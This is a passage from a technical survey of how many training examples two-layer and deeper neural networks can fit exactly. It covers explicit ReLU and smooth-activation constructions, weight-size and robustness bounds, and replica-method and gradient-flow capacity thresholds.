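For example, suppose the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have labels 3 and $-5$, and a third input lies at $(2,2)$. The line through the first two is $u\cdot x=1$ with $u=(1,1)$, and the equations give $q=(3,-5)$. With boundaries at $b=0.5$ and $b=1.5$, and $\delta=0.05$, the first pair gives $(0.65-0.5)/0.05=3$ at $(1,0)$ and $(0.25-0.5)/0.05=-5$ at $(0,1)$. The second pair is off at both inputs. At $(2,2)$, each pair gives $-4$, and subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.

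There are $\lceil n/d\rceil$ slabs with four neurons each, so the width is $4\lceil n/d\rceil$, or 200 in the running example. The construction fits any real labels on inputs in general position, but the published proof has a small gap. The definition of general position allows $d$ inputs to lie on a hyperplane through the origin, and then the equations for $q$ may have no solution. Perturbing the bias as well as the weights adds a constant to $q\cdot x$ and closes the gap.

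Combining these pairs with the ordered cuts of the one-neuron-per-example network halves the width. The construction sorts the inputs along a direction $u$, divides them into consecutive groups of $d+1$, and makes a cut just before each group. For each cut, one pair of neurons with a perturbed bias adds a function $q_j\cdot x+c_j$ at every input beyond the cut. The first pair fits the first group, the second corrects the second group without affecting the first, and so on. Each step has a solution because a function of this form can match any given values at $d+1$ points in general position.

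The construction uses $2\lceil n/(d+1)\rceil$ neurons in total, which is 96 in the running example. By parameter counting, a ReLU network needs at least $n/(d+1)$ neurons, here 48, so the total is twice this lower bound.

### Smooth activations and the rank of the Jacobian

With a smooth activation such as tanh, the difference between two nearly equal neurons only approximates a derivative. Madden and Thrampoulidis obtain exact fits by studying the Jacobian instead. They fix the output weights and differentiate the training outputs only with respect to the hidden weights. With every output weight equal to 1, row $i$ of this matrix is

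$$\big(\psi'(w_1\cdot x_i)\,x_i,\ \dots,\ \psi'(w_m\cdot x_i)\,x_i\big).$$

The matrix has $n$ rows and $md$ columns, so its rank is at most $\min(md,n)$. They prove that if $\psi'$ is analytic (equal to a convergent power series near every point) and not a polynomial, the rank equals this maximum for almost all weights and inputs. In the running example, 50 neurons give a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix that is almost always invertible.

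The proof needs only one example of full rank. A matrix has rank $n$ exactly when at least one of its $n\times n$ subdeterminants is nonzero. The sum of the squares of these subdeterminants is an analytic function of the weights and inputs, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if the rank is $n$ for one choice of weights and inputs, it is $n$ for almost every choice.

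A suitable example comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *When Expressivity Meets Trainability* (2021), in the simplified form that Madden and Thrampoulidis give. It places 50 inputs on each of the 20 coordinate axes. An input on the third axis has only its third coordinate nonzero, so its row of the Jacobian involves only the third weight of each neuron. The Jacobian then splits into 20 separate blocks of size $50\times50$, and each block has full rank for typical weights if $\psi'$ is not a polynomial. The argument works even though these inputs are far from general position.

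Polynomials need a more careful proof, because for 100,000 inputs with 100 coordinates, the example on the axes works only if $\psi'$ has at least 1,000 nonzero coefficients. Madden and Thrampoulidis expand the determinants directly, which gives the exact rank for polynomials too, and find that $\psi'(t)=t^3$ is enough here.

### Doubling the width

Full rank at one setting $W_0$ of the hidden weights means that small changes to the weights can move the $n$ outputs in every direction. Write $F(W)$ for the list of outputs. For any label list $y$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, there are hidden weights $W$ near $W_0$ with

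$$F(W)=F(W_0)+\varepsilon\,\big(y-F(W_0)\big).$$

The outputs have moved only a small part of the way towards the labels, but rearranging the equation gives the labels exactly:

$$y=\frac1\varepsilon F(W)-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}F(W_0).$$

The right-hand side is a two-layer network with twice as many neurons. Half of them have hidden weights $W$ and output weights multiplied by $1/\varepsilon$. The other half keep the hidden weights $W_0$ and have output weights multiplied by $-(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$.

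A small example with exponential activation shows why the second half is useful. The inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with labels 3 and $-5$. One exponential neuron cannot fit them, because its output has the same sign on every input. At $W_0=(0,0)$, the neuron's outputs are $(1,1)$ and the Jacobian is the identity matrix. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the outputs must move to $(1.2,\,0.4)$, which the weights $(\ln1.2,\ \ln0.4)$ produce. Giving this neuron an output weight of 10 and the neuron at $W_0$ an output weight of $-9$ yields $10\times(1.2,\,0.4)-9\times(1,1)=(3,-5)$, so two neurons fit both labels exactly.

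In general, the number of neurons $m$ must satisfy $(m/2)\,d\ge n$, because only half of them count towards the bound. Madden and Thrampoulidis conclude that an even width with $md\ge2n$ is enough to fit every real labelling, for all inputs outside a set of zero volume. The running example needs 100 neurons. The activation only has to be analytic near one point, because the biases can move every neuron's weighted sum close to it. ReLU does not qualify, because it is linear near every point where it is analytic and so fails the degree condition for polynomials.

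Zhang and colleagues (2021) reach the same width by starting with two mirrored halves whose outputs cancel. By the inverse function theorem, a small change to the hidden weights can then produce a small multiple of the labels, and larger output weights scale this up to the labels themselves. Their proof covers smooth activations such as tanh but not ReLU. They also study how to train such narrow networks.

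None of these proofs gives a formula for $W$, but Madden and Thrampoulidis describe a test for any particular set of inputs. The test is to draw random hidden weights for half the network's neurons, scale them down so that the power series converges, and compute the rank of the Jacobian. If the rank is $n$, the full network can fit every labelling of those inputs.

The test requires only that the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the tangent kernel be positive, however small. Convergence proofs also depend on how large $\lambda$ is. Montanari and Zhong obtained a memorisation result from a bound on $\lambda$, but they needed extra logarithmic factors in the width, and their result holds with high probability over random inputs.

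### How far the constructions are from the minimum

For the running example, with 1,000 inputs of 20 coordinates and one label each, the widths are as follows.

| Network | Labels | Inputs | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for smooth activations | Almost every real labelling | Any | 46 | 1,012 |
| Threshold slabs | Every two-class labelling | General position | 50 | 1,100 |
| ReLU pairs with ordered cuts | Every real labelling | General position | 96 | 2,112 |
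| Smooth activation, doubled width | Every real labelling | Almost all | 100 | 2,200 |
| ReLU slabs | Every real labelling | General position | 200 | 4,400 |
| One neuron per example | Every real labelling | Any distinct | 1,000 | 22,000 |

The threshold network comes close to 46 only because it fits class labels, and that minimum does not apply to them. For real-valued labels, a threshold network would need 1,000 neurons. The ordered cuts use slightly fewer neurons than the smooth construction because they also adjust the biases.

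With one-dimensional inputs, the factor of two for ReLU arises because parameter counting gives too low a bound. It shows only that $n/2$ neurons are necessary, while counting bends shows that $n-2$ are, and the ordered cuts use $n$ or $n+1$. With more coordinates, the minimum for fitting every labelling of typical inputs could lie anywhere between the two bounds, which are 48 and 96 for ReLU in the running example.

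No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have closed this factor-of-two gap for two-layer networks. Recent work has mostly been on other questions. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, for instance, determines how the required size grows with the number of examples, but only up to constant factors, so its result cannot close the gap.

*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, from October 2026, lets the network size depend on the labels instead of requiring one size to work for all of them. It studies two-class image data and networks of threshold neurons whose output does not change when the image shifts. The size depends on how many balls it takes to cover each class, where balls can be larger the further they are from the other class. If the classes are well separated, a few balls may cover thousands of images, and a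 randomised algorithm then builds a small network that classifies all of them correctly. With arbitrary labels, neighbouring images may have opposite labels, so each ball may cover only one image and this advantage can disappear.

### Several outputs

With $K$ label values per example, the simplest extension gives each output its own block of $2n/d$ smooth neurons and sets the output weights between different blocks to zero. The width is then $2nK/d$, apart from rounding, and the number of parameters is

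$$P=\frac{2nK}{d}\,(d+K+1)=2nK\left(1+\frac{K+1}{d}\right).$$

The parameter count is therefore about $2(1+K/d)$ times $nK$. This factor grows with $K$ because every neuron has $K$ output weights and the construction uses only one of them. In the running example with 10 label values per input, the network has 1,000 neurons and 31,000 parameters for 10,000 label values, and 9,000 of its 10,000 output weights are zero.

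When $2K>d$, Madden and Thrampoulidis get a smaller network by using one neuron per example and solving for the output weights. This network has $n(d+K+1)$ parameters, or $1+(d+1)/K$ for each of the $nK$ label values. With $d=20$ and $K=100$, that is 1.21 parameters per label value, compared with 12.1 for separate blocks. The better of the two methods needs at most about three parameters per label value, with the worst case at $2K=d$.

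Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained the network described at the start on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Each image had 2,352 coordinates, and the network had ten outputs. Because $K$ is tiny compared with $d$, giving each output its own block of neurons wastes little. Each output needs 44 neurons, whether smooth or ReLU, for a total of 440. If the images are in general position, the network's 512 ReLU neurons could therefore fit any 500,000 real numbers exactly.

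Fitting class labels can take fewer parameters than there are label values. Yun and colleagues show that $4n/d+4K$ ReLU neurons are enough to fit any assignment of $K$ classes to inputs in general position. Four ReLU neurons can produce a flat-topped bump that equals 1 on a slab containing $d$ inputs of one class and 0 on all the other training inputs. Each class needs at most one slab with fewer than $d$ inputs, so $n/d+K$ slabs are enough. With 1,000 inputs, 20 coordinates and ten classes, this takes 240 neurons and 7,440 parameters to fit a table of 10,000 zeros and ones. The lower bound allows this exact fit because these are class labels.

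### What a second hidden layer changes

A second hidden layer removes the need for general position. Yun and colleagues prove that a three-layer ReLU network with about $2\sqrt n$ neurons in each hidden layer can fit every list of real labels between $-1$ and 1 on any distinct inputs. They choose the weights so that each example has its own pattern of on and off neurons. For the running example, two hidden layers of 64 neurons each are enough, even if all the inputs lie on a line. A two-layer network would need at least 998 neurons in that case.

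On typical inputs of this size, the deeper network has no advantage. It has 128 hidden neurons and 5,569 parameters, while the two-layer ReLU network with ordered cuts has 96 neurons and 2,112 parameters. The deeper network saves neurons when $n$ is large and $d$ stays fixed. For a million inputs with 20 coordinates, the three-layer construction needs 4,000 neurons and the smooth two-layer one needs 100,000. The three-layer construction still has more parameters, about 4 million compared with about 2.2 million.

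The same authors calculate that a classification network with three hidden layers of 2,000, 2,000 and 4,000 neurons could fit any labelling of a million images into 1,000 classes, about the size of the ImageNet dataset. Madden extends the doubling argument to deeper networks with smooth activations by applying it to the last hidden layer.

### The size of the weights

Each pair of ReLU neurons works by dividing by a number $\delta$ small enough that the perturbation does not turn either neuron on or off at any training input. With many inputs, some lie very close to the boundary where a neuron turns on or off, so $\delta$ has to be correspondingly small.

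Bubeck and colleagues calculate the effect for random inputs on a sphere of radius 1 with random labels of $\pm1$. They measure a network by its total weight,

$$\sum_{j=1}^m |v_j|\sqrt{\lVert w_j\rVert^2+b_j^2}.$$

In their slab construction, $1/\delta$ is at least of order $n\sqrt d$, so with $n/d$ slabs the total weight is at least of order $n^2/\sqrt d$. For 1,000 inputs with 20 coordinates, ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 per neuron and 220,000 in all. Individual neurons contribute around 1,000 to the output, and these contributions almost cancel to leave a label of size 1. An error of one part in a thousand in a single output weight can therefore change the output by as much as the label itself.

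Some growth in the weights is unavoidable. Bubeck and colleagues prove that for some inputs and $\pm1$ labels, any two-layer network that removes even half of the squared error has total weight at least $\sqrt n/(8L)$, where $L$ is the steepest slope of the activation. In the proof, the labels are random signs. A neuron with weight 1 has a correlation of at most about $2L\sqrt n$ with them, while a network needs a correlation of at least $n/4$ to remove half of the squared error. With ReLU and 1,000 examples the bound is only about 4, so the slab construction is far from the best possible.

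Weights also grow when the inputs are only just in general position. Suppose 1,000 inputs move gradually onto a line, with labels that alternately rise and fall along it. Before the inputs reach the line, 96 ReLU neurons can always fit the labels, but they cannot once the inputs are on it. If the weights stayed bounded, some sequence of them would converge to a network that fits the labels on the line. No such network exists, so the weights must grow without limit as the inputs approach the line.

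Large cancelling weights also make the network's output change abruptly between training inputs. Shmalo (2026) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*. For random inputs and noisy labels, any two-layer ReLU network of width $m$ that fits the labels has, with high probability, a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, regardless of the size of its weights. In high dimensions, if the inputs are well separated, $2n$ neurons can fit the labels with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with $n$.

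A step in Shmalo's proof gives a much larger lower bound on the slab network's Lipschitz constant. Each ReLU neuron makes the slope of the network's output jump where the input crosses the neuron's boundary, and jumps on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. If the Lipschitz constant is $\Lambda$, no jump can exceed $2\Lambda$. The jumps in the slab construction are about $1/\delta$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least about $1/(2\delta)$, or roughly 2,000 for 1,000 random inputs with 20 coordinates. The general lower bound at width 200 is only of order $\sqrt5$, so most of this steepness comes from the construction.

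Bubeck and colleagues also construct networks that allow some error. Their tangent-kernel network again uses pairs of nearly equal ReLU neurons, but it draws the main weights $u$ at random and uses the labels only to choose the small perturbation $q$, which is the sum of $y_ix_i$ over the inputs where the neuron is on. Each new pair fits part of the remaining error and reduces the squared error by a fraction of about $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors. If the inputs are well spread out, about $(n/d)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ neurons reduce the squared error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, again up to logarithmic factors. The total weight is still at least of order $n\sqrt n$.

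To reduce the weights, Bubeck and colleagues perturb the neurons in complex rather than real directions. The resulting network, which they call the harmonic network, has a total weight of order $\sqrt n$ up to logarithmic factors, close to the minimum. The result assumes nearly orthogonal inputs, bounded labels and a number of examples at most polynomial in $d$. The network needs about $n/(d\varepsilon)$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, with the error on each example capped at 1. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that the width grows to order $n^2/d$ at $\varepsilon=1/n$, which is about 50,000 neurons in the running example.

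## Calculated thresholds for random data

The constructions and lower bounds above concern every labelling, or almost every labelling, of a set of inputs. If the inputs and labels are both random, the network only has to fit the labelling that was drawn, and it may fail on rare ones. This relaxation does not help with real-valued labels drawn from a continuous distribution, because the representability barrier still applies. For class labels, it raises the number of examples a network can fit, often up to a sharp threshold. When $n$ and $d$ are large, a fit almost certainly exists just below the threshold and almost certainly does not exist just above it.

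Some of these thresholds have been proved. Others were calculated with methods from statistical physics, which have a good record on such problems but include steps that nobody has proved in general.

### Cover's count

A single neuron without a bias gives input $x$ the label $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. Take $n$ inputs in general position, which here means that any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Cover's 1965 formula for the number of labellings the neuron can produce is

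$$C(n,d)=2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}.$$

The proof adds one input at a time. Suppose the neuron can produce some labelling of the first $n$ inputs with a boundary that passes exactly through the new input. Tilting the boundary slightly one way or the other then gives the new input either label, so this labelling extends in two ways. Every other labelling extends in only one. Making the boundary pass through a given point puts one linear constraint on $w$, which leaves a problem in $d-1$ dimensions, so $C(n,d-1)$ labellings extend twice. Therefore

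$$C(n+1,d)=C(n,d)+C(n,d-1).$$

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) solves this recursion by counting paths, which is where the binomial coefficients come from.

Dividing $C(n,d)$ by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labellings that the neuron can fit. This fraction equals the probability that $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin give fewer than $d$ heads. At $n=d$ there are $d-1$ tosses, so the probability is 1 and the neuron can fit every labelling. At $n=d+1$ it can fit all but two. At $n=2d$ there are $2d-1$ tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than $d$ times. Each is equally likely to do so, and the fraction is therefore one half.

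With $d=20$, the neuron can fit all labellings of 20 inputs, 97% of those of 30, half of those of 40 and about 8% of those of 50. The drop becomes steeper as $d$ grows. With $d=2000$, the neuron can fit only about one in a thousand labellings when the number of inputs is 5% above $2d$. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) also uses the formula to show that if randomly labelled inputs arrive one by one, the neuron can separate $2d$ of them on average, which is also the average number of coin tosses needed to get $d$ heads.

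With a bias, which works like one more weight, the sum runs up to $i=d$. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses this version as an upper bound for any set of inputs. Inputs that are not in general position allow fewer labellings, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the exact number is harder to find for them. For example, if all the inputs lie on a line, a neuron with a bias can produce only $2n$ labellings, however large $d$ is.

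*Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) reports that capacity exceeds $2d$ for correlated patterns. Correlation among the inputs alone cannot cause this if they are in general position and all labellings are equally likely, because Cover's count does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The gain must come from labels that are unbalanced or related to the inputs.

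### Gardner's volume of solutions

Cover's argument relies on the output being linear in the weights, so it does not extend to networks with a trained hidden layer. In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner introduced a more flexible approach, which measures how much of the weight space fits the data.

The length of $w$ does not affect the sign of $w\cdot x$, so we can restrict $w$ to a sphere. Let $Z$ be the fraction of the sphere where $w$ labels all $n$ examples correctly. Each new example reduces $Z$, and the capacity is the ratio $n/d$ at which $Z$ typically reaches zero.

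The obvious quantity to calculate, the average of $Z$ over random labels, is useless here. Any fixed $w$ gets each random label right with probability one half, so the average is exactly $2^{-n}$ whatever $d$ is, and it never reaches zero. The average of $\ln Z$ describes the typical case much better. To calculate it, physicists use the replica method, which starts from the identity

$$\overline{\ln Z}=\lim_{r\to0}\frac1r\ln\overline{Z^r},$$

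where the bar denotes an average over the data. When $r$ is a whole number, $Z^r$ is the fraction of $r$-tuples of weight vectors that all fit the same data. Its average depends only on the overlaps between these vectors, meaning the cosines of the angles between them. The calculation then extends the result from whole numbers to $r\to0$, and this step has no general proof.

It also needs an assumption about the overlaps. The simplest, called replica symmetry, is that every pair of vectors has the same overlap. As $n/d$ grows, the weight vectors that fit the data become more similar, and their overlap reaches 1 at capacity.

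Gardner also considered a margin $\kappa$, which requires every input to lie at least a distance $\kappa$ on the correct side of the boundary. For inputs with independent standard normal coordinates, the capacity is

$$\alpha_c(\kappa)=\left[\int_{-\kappa}^{\infty}(t+\kappa)^2\,\frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt\right]^{-1}.$$

At $\kappa=0$ the integral is one half and the capacity is 2, which agrees with Cover's result. At $\kappa=1$ the capacity is 0.52, about three quarters lower. Mathematicians have since proved this formula for $\kappa\ge0$, where the weight vectors that fit the data form a convex set (after filling in the sphere) and replica symmetry gives the correct answer.

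### Labels that partly follow a rule

Real data sets are rarely pure noise. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, March 2026) studies data that mixes random labels with labels that follow a rule. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the examples get their label from a hidden rule, the sign of $w_\star\cdot x$ for a fixed random vector $w_\star$. The remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ get a random label, which the model can only memorise. Nothing in the training data marks which labels are random.

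For a single linear neuron, the threshold depends on the loss function. Zero squared loss requires the $d$ weights to fit every label exactly, so the threshold is $n/d=1$ for every positive $\varepsilon$, and the rule does not help.

The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, is zero once the output lies far enough on the correct side, so a neuron can reach zero loss whenever the labels are separable. Farné and colleagues find that the threshold $\alpha=n/d$ then solves

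$$1=\alpha\left[\frac12-\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\alpha(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi}\right)\right].$$

When all the labels are random ($\varepsilon=1$), the arctangent term vanishes and $\alpha=2$, as Cover found. The threshold is about 3.8 when 10% of the labels are random and about 8.5 when 1% are. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, roughly like $[2\pi^2/(3\varepsilon)]^{1/3}$, because labels that all follow the rule are always separable.

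As the share of random labels falls, the threshold rises, but the neuron stores fewer random labels per weight. At the threshold, it stores two per weight when all labels are random, about 0.38 when 10% are, and 0.085 when 1% are. About half of these random labels match the rule by chance. The neuron can fit more examples because most of their labels follow the rule and require almost no storage.

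These results depend on the replica method, though the method is most reliable for convex problems, such as training a linear neuron with either loss. The model also covers kernel regression, which corresponds to an infinitely wide two-layer network with fixed random hidden weights. With a nonlinear activation, this network can fit all the labels, including the random ones, at any fixed ratio $n/d$.

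### Two-layer committee machines

The volume calculation also works for some networks with a hidden layer. The standard example is the tree committee machine, which divides the $d$ input coordinates into $m$ equal blocks and gives each hidden neuron one block. The output is

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m c_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x_j)\Big),$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$th block and the output weights $c_j=\pm1$ stay fixed. Each coordinate has one trainable weight, so there are $d$ weights in total instead of $md$, and $n/d$ again measures labels per weight.

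With a nonlinear activation, the weight settings that fit the data no longer form a convex set. They can form clusters within clusters, so that some pairs of solutions overlap much more than others. Replica symmetry then gives the wrong capacity. A better approximation allows two values of the overlap, one within clusters and one between them. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, allowed an unlimited hierarchy of clusters. They took $n$ and $d$ to infinity first and then the width $m$, and obtained these capacities in labels per weight:

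| Activation | Symmetry breaks at | Capacity assuming symmetry | With one level of clusters | With the full hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.721 | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| tanh | 1.753 | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| erf (another S-shaped curve) | 1.720 | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 1.806 | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |

The symmetric assumption overestimates the capacity for all four activations, by about 11% for ReLU. One level of clusters removes most of the error.

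The equations are hard to solve at the threshold, so Annesi and colleagues calculated how fast the logarithm of the solution volume shrinks as the required margin increases. Near capacity this rate grows like $1/(\alpha_c-\alpha)$, so its reciprocal falls linearly to zero at $\alpha_c$. They found the threshold by extending that line to zero from calculations with 100 levels of clusters. They point out that nobody has proved this growth law, so "exact" in their title means exact within the replica method.

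A hidden layer of this kind raises the capacity from 2 labels per weight to at most 2.65, so the number of weights must still grow in proportion to $n$. These figures do not directly apply to ordinary two-layer networks, in which every hidden neuron receives all $d$ coordinates and the output weights are trainable.

Gradient descent may also fail to reach capacity. Annesi and colleagues tested it on a simpler nonconvex problem, a single neuron with a negative margin, which allows inputs to lie slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. It did not reach the calculated capacity. Another algorithm, incremental approximate message passing, provably reaches capacity if the overlaps between typical solutions fill an interval without a gap. However, Annesi and colleagues found a gap in some ranges of the margin and of $n/d$, where the guarantee therefore does not apply.

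### The effect of a fixed margin

Committee-machine capacities are calculated for one activation at a time. A bound by Montanari and Zhong covers ordinary two-layer networks and a broad class of activations, but it limits the weights and requires a margin. The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates and the labels are random signs. Every hidden weight vector has length at most $L$, and the root-mean-square size of the output weights is also at most $L$. The network must achieve $y_if(x_i)>\delta$ on some fixed fraction of the examples greater than one half. Montanari and Zhong prove that if such a network exists with more than a fixed positive probability, then

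$$n\le C\,md\,\log(Ld/\delta)$$

for some constant $C$. If $L$ and $1/\delta$ grow no faster than a power of $d$, the capacity is at most of order $md\log d$.

The proof replaces the infinitely many networks with a finite grid. About $(Ld/\delta)^{c\,md}$ grid points, for some constant $c$, are enough for every allowed setting of the weights to have one nearby. The nearby grid network's outputs are close enough to the original's that a label fitted with margin $\delta$ generally keeps the right sign. Each grid network matches random labels only by chance, so the probability that it gets at least three quarters of 1,000 labels right, for example, is below $10^{-54}$. Some grid network can therefore succeed only if the grid is exponentially large in $n$, which requires $md\log(Ld/\delta)$ to be at least of order $n$.

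The bound must grow without limit as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, because a network with the saw-shaped activation mentioned earlier can classify far more than $md$ examples with tiny margins. A fixed margin rules out such solutions by limiting how many digits of each weight can matter. An exact fit to labels of $\pm1$ has margin 1, so the bound also applies to regression. The bound matches, up to logarithmic factors, the width at which their kernel theorem guarantees a fit for random inputs.

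### Quadratic networks and two meanings of the threshold

Networks with the activation $\psi(t)=t^2$ are simple enough that we can calculate a threshold for real-valued labels. As shown earlier, such a network computes $x^{\top}Ax$ for a symmetric matrix $A$ with about $d^2/2$ free entries, so the relevant number of examples is proportional to $d^2$. In *The Nuclear Route*, Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025) studied networks of width at least $d$ whose output weights all have the same positive value, so $A$ has no negative eigenvalues but is otherwise unrestricted. They also subtracted from each neuron's output its average over random inputs.

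If the labels are pure noise, the threshold is $n=d^2/4$, about half the number of free entries in $A$. With $d=20$, that is roughly 100 labels for 210 free entries. The threshold is this low because $A$ cannot have negative eigenvalues. A similar constraint has a similar effect on $n$ random linear equations in $N$ unknowns that must be nonnegative. They have no solution exactly when a certain set of $N+1$ random vectors in $n$ dimensions all lie on one side of a hyperplane. By Cover's count, this is likely until $N$ exceeds about $2n$, so about twice as many unknowns as equations are needed. If the network has at least $d$ positive and $d$ negative output weights, it can represent every symmetric matrix, and the threshold rises to about $d^2/2$.

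The value $d^2/4$ is also, to leading order, the largest number of random points through which one can expect to draw an ellipsoid centred at the origin.

Erba and colleagues mainly study labels that come from another quadratic network, the teacher, of width $m^*$. Without noise, an exact fit exists for any number of examples, because the teacher's own matrix provides one. A threshold for the existence of a fit would therefore be infinite. They instead define the threshold as the number of examples at which the set of exact fits shrinks to a single matrix. With $\kappa^*=m^*/d$ and vanishing noise, it is

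$$\frac{n}{d^2}=\frac{1+2\kappa^*-\kappa^{*2}}{4}\quad\text{for }\kappa^*<1,\qquad \frac{n}{d^2}=\frac12\quad\text{for }\kappa^*\ge1.$$

For a teacher of width $0.2d$, this gives $n=0.34d^2$. Without noise, this is the number of examples that determine the network completely. With even a little noise, it is also a memorisation limit, because many networks fit the data exactly when there are fewer examples and none do when there are more. Noisy labels from a teacher are therefore easier to fit than pure noise, as in the rules-and-facts model with hinge loss.

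Training can learn the rule before it is the only exact fit. When the teacher is much narrower than $d$ and there is no noise, training with vanishingly small weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) recovers the teacher from about $3m^*d$ examples. Many other exact fits remain at that point, and they disappear only near $d^2/4$ examples.

Erba and colleagues prove their formula for the training loss when the weight decay is positive. They obtain the threshold by letting the weight decay go to zero, a step they justify only heuristically. For pure noise, rigorous work on the ellipsoid problem supports the value $d^2/4$.

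Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, extended the analysis to networks narrower than $d$. They follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, again with vanishing weight decay. With noisy labels, their threshold is the largest $n$ at which training fits every label exactly. They conjecture that the solution training reaches also becomes isolated at this threshold, apart from changes to the weights that leave $A$ the same. Other solutions might exist elsewhere, because the problem is no longer convex in $A$ when the width is below $d$.

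If the network and the teacher have the same width $m\le d$, the threshold is $md-m^2/2$ to leading order. This is the number of free parameters in a matrix $A$ of rank $m$, not counting rotations of the hidden weights that leave $A$ unchanged. Once the width reaches $(d+m^*)/2$, the noiseless threshold agrees with that of Erba and colleagues, and adding more neurons does not raise it.

Between these widths, the formula can conflict with the representability barrier. For a network of width $0.3d$ and a teacher of width $0.2d$, it gives about $0.280d^2$ examples as the noise vanishes. But the network has only about $0.255d^2$ free parameters, so it cannot exactly fit more labels than that if they contain continuous noise, however small. Either at least one simplifying assumption fails there, or the formula gives something other than the largest number of noisy labels the network can fit. Martin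 and colleagues assume, among other things, that the training dynamics settle into a steady state and no longer depend on their early history, and they leave a rigorous treatment to later work. They also replace the matrices $xx^{\top}$ with Gaussian matrices of the same covariance. Simulations with $d=150$ support this replacement, but its validity for training is a conjecture.

### Gradient flow on pure noise

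Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, calculated a threshold for training with more general activations. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x),$$

with every hidden weight vector held at length 1. The inputs have standard normal coordinates, and the labels are independent normal noise with standard deviation $\tau$. The load $\alpha=n/(md)$ is the number of labels per hidden weight.

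Such a network needs large output weights to fit noise, as the earlier lower bound on total weight suggests. A theorem by Peter Bartlett implies that the average size of these output weights must be at least of order $\tau\sqrt{\alpha m}$.

Montanari and Urbani therefore set every output weight to $\gamma\sqrt m$ and first trained only the hidden weights. With $\tau=1$, their calculation gives a critical value $\gamma^*(\alpha)$ between 0 and 1 for each load $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Gradient flow drives the training error to zero when $\gamma$ is above this value and stalls at a positive error when $\gamma$ is below it. The critical value rises with $\alpha$, so a network that must store more labels per weight needs larger output weights. If the calculation is right, gradient flow can fit pure noise at any load below one label per hidden weight, without the extra factors of $n$ or $d$ that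 many convergence proofs require.

They solved the equations numerically and recorded how long the training error took to fall below $10^{-7}\tau^2$. This time grows without limit as the load $\alpha$ approaches the threshold $\alpha^*$, roughly like $1/(\alpha^*-\alpha)^2$, and they estimated $\alpha^*$ by fitting this curve.

When the output weights are trained too, starting them below the threshold delays the fit but does not prevent it. If they start at $\gamma_0\sqrt m$ with $\gamma_0<\gamma^*(\alpha)$, training has three stages. First, in a time of order $1/m$, small movements of the hidden weights cancel the linear part of the network's output. Next, in a time of order 1, the hidden weights move substantially and the error falls to the level at which it would stall if the output weights were fixed. Then, over a time of order $m$, the output weights grow until $\gamma$ reaches approximately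 $\gamma^*(\alpha)$, where the error vanishes. If the output weights start at a size that does not grow with $m$, the network stays close to the zero function for longer, but it still fits the labels in a time of order $m$.

The calculation uses dynamical mean-field theory, a physics method that replaces the interacting weights with a few averaged quantities evolving in time. Montanari and Urbani first replace the network's random errors with Gaussian ones with the same mean and covariance, and they take the width to infinity only after $n$ and $d$. Their simulations of real two-layer networks trained with stochastic gradient descent follow the predicted curves closely. They prove lower bounds on how long overfitting takes, but the threshold comes from numerical solutions of the approximate equations.

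## Proofs that gradient descent fits any labels

Most proofs that gradient descent fits any labels need far more hidden weights than the roughly one per label in Montanari and Urbani's calculation. They usually show that the Jacobian has full rank at the random starting point, and then that training removes all the error before the weights move far enough for the rank to drop.

### A condition that guarantees convergence

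Gradient flow on the squared loss moves the parameters according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-J^{\top}e,$$

where $e$ is the vector of current errors. Write $r$ for the error vector at the start and $\alpha$ for the smallest singular value of the starting Jacobian, which is the square root of the tangent kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, so that moving the parameters a distance $\rho$ changes $J$ by at most $L\rho$ in spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector). If

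$$4L\lVert r\rVert\le\alpha^2,$$

the training error falls exponentially to zero.

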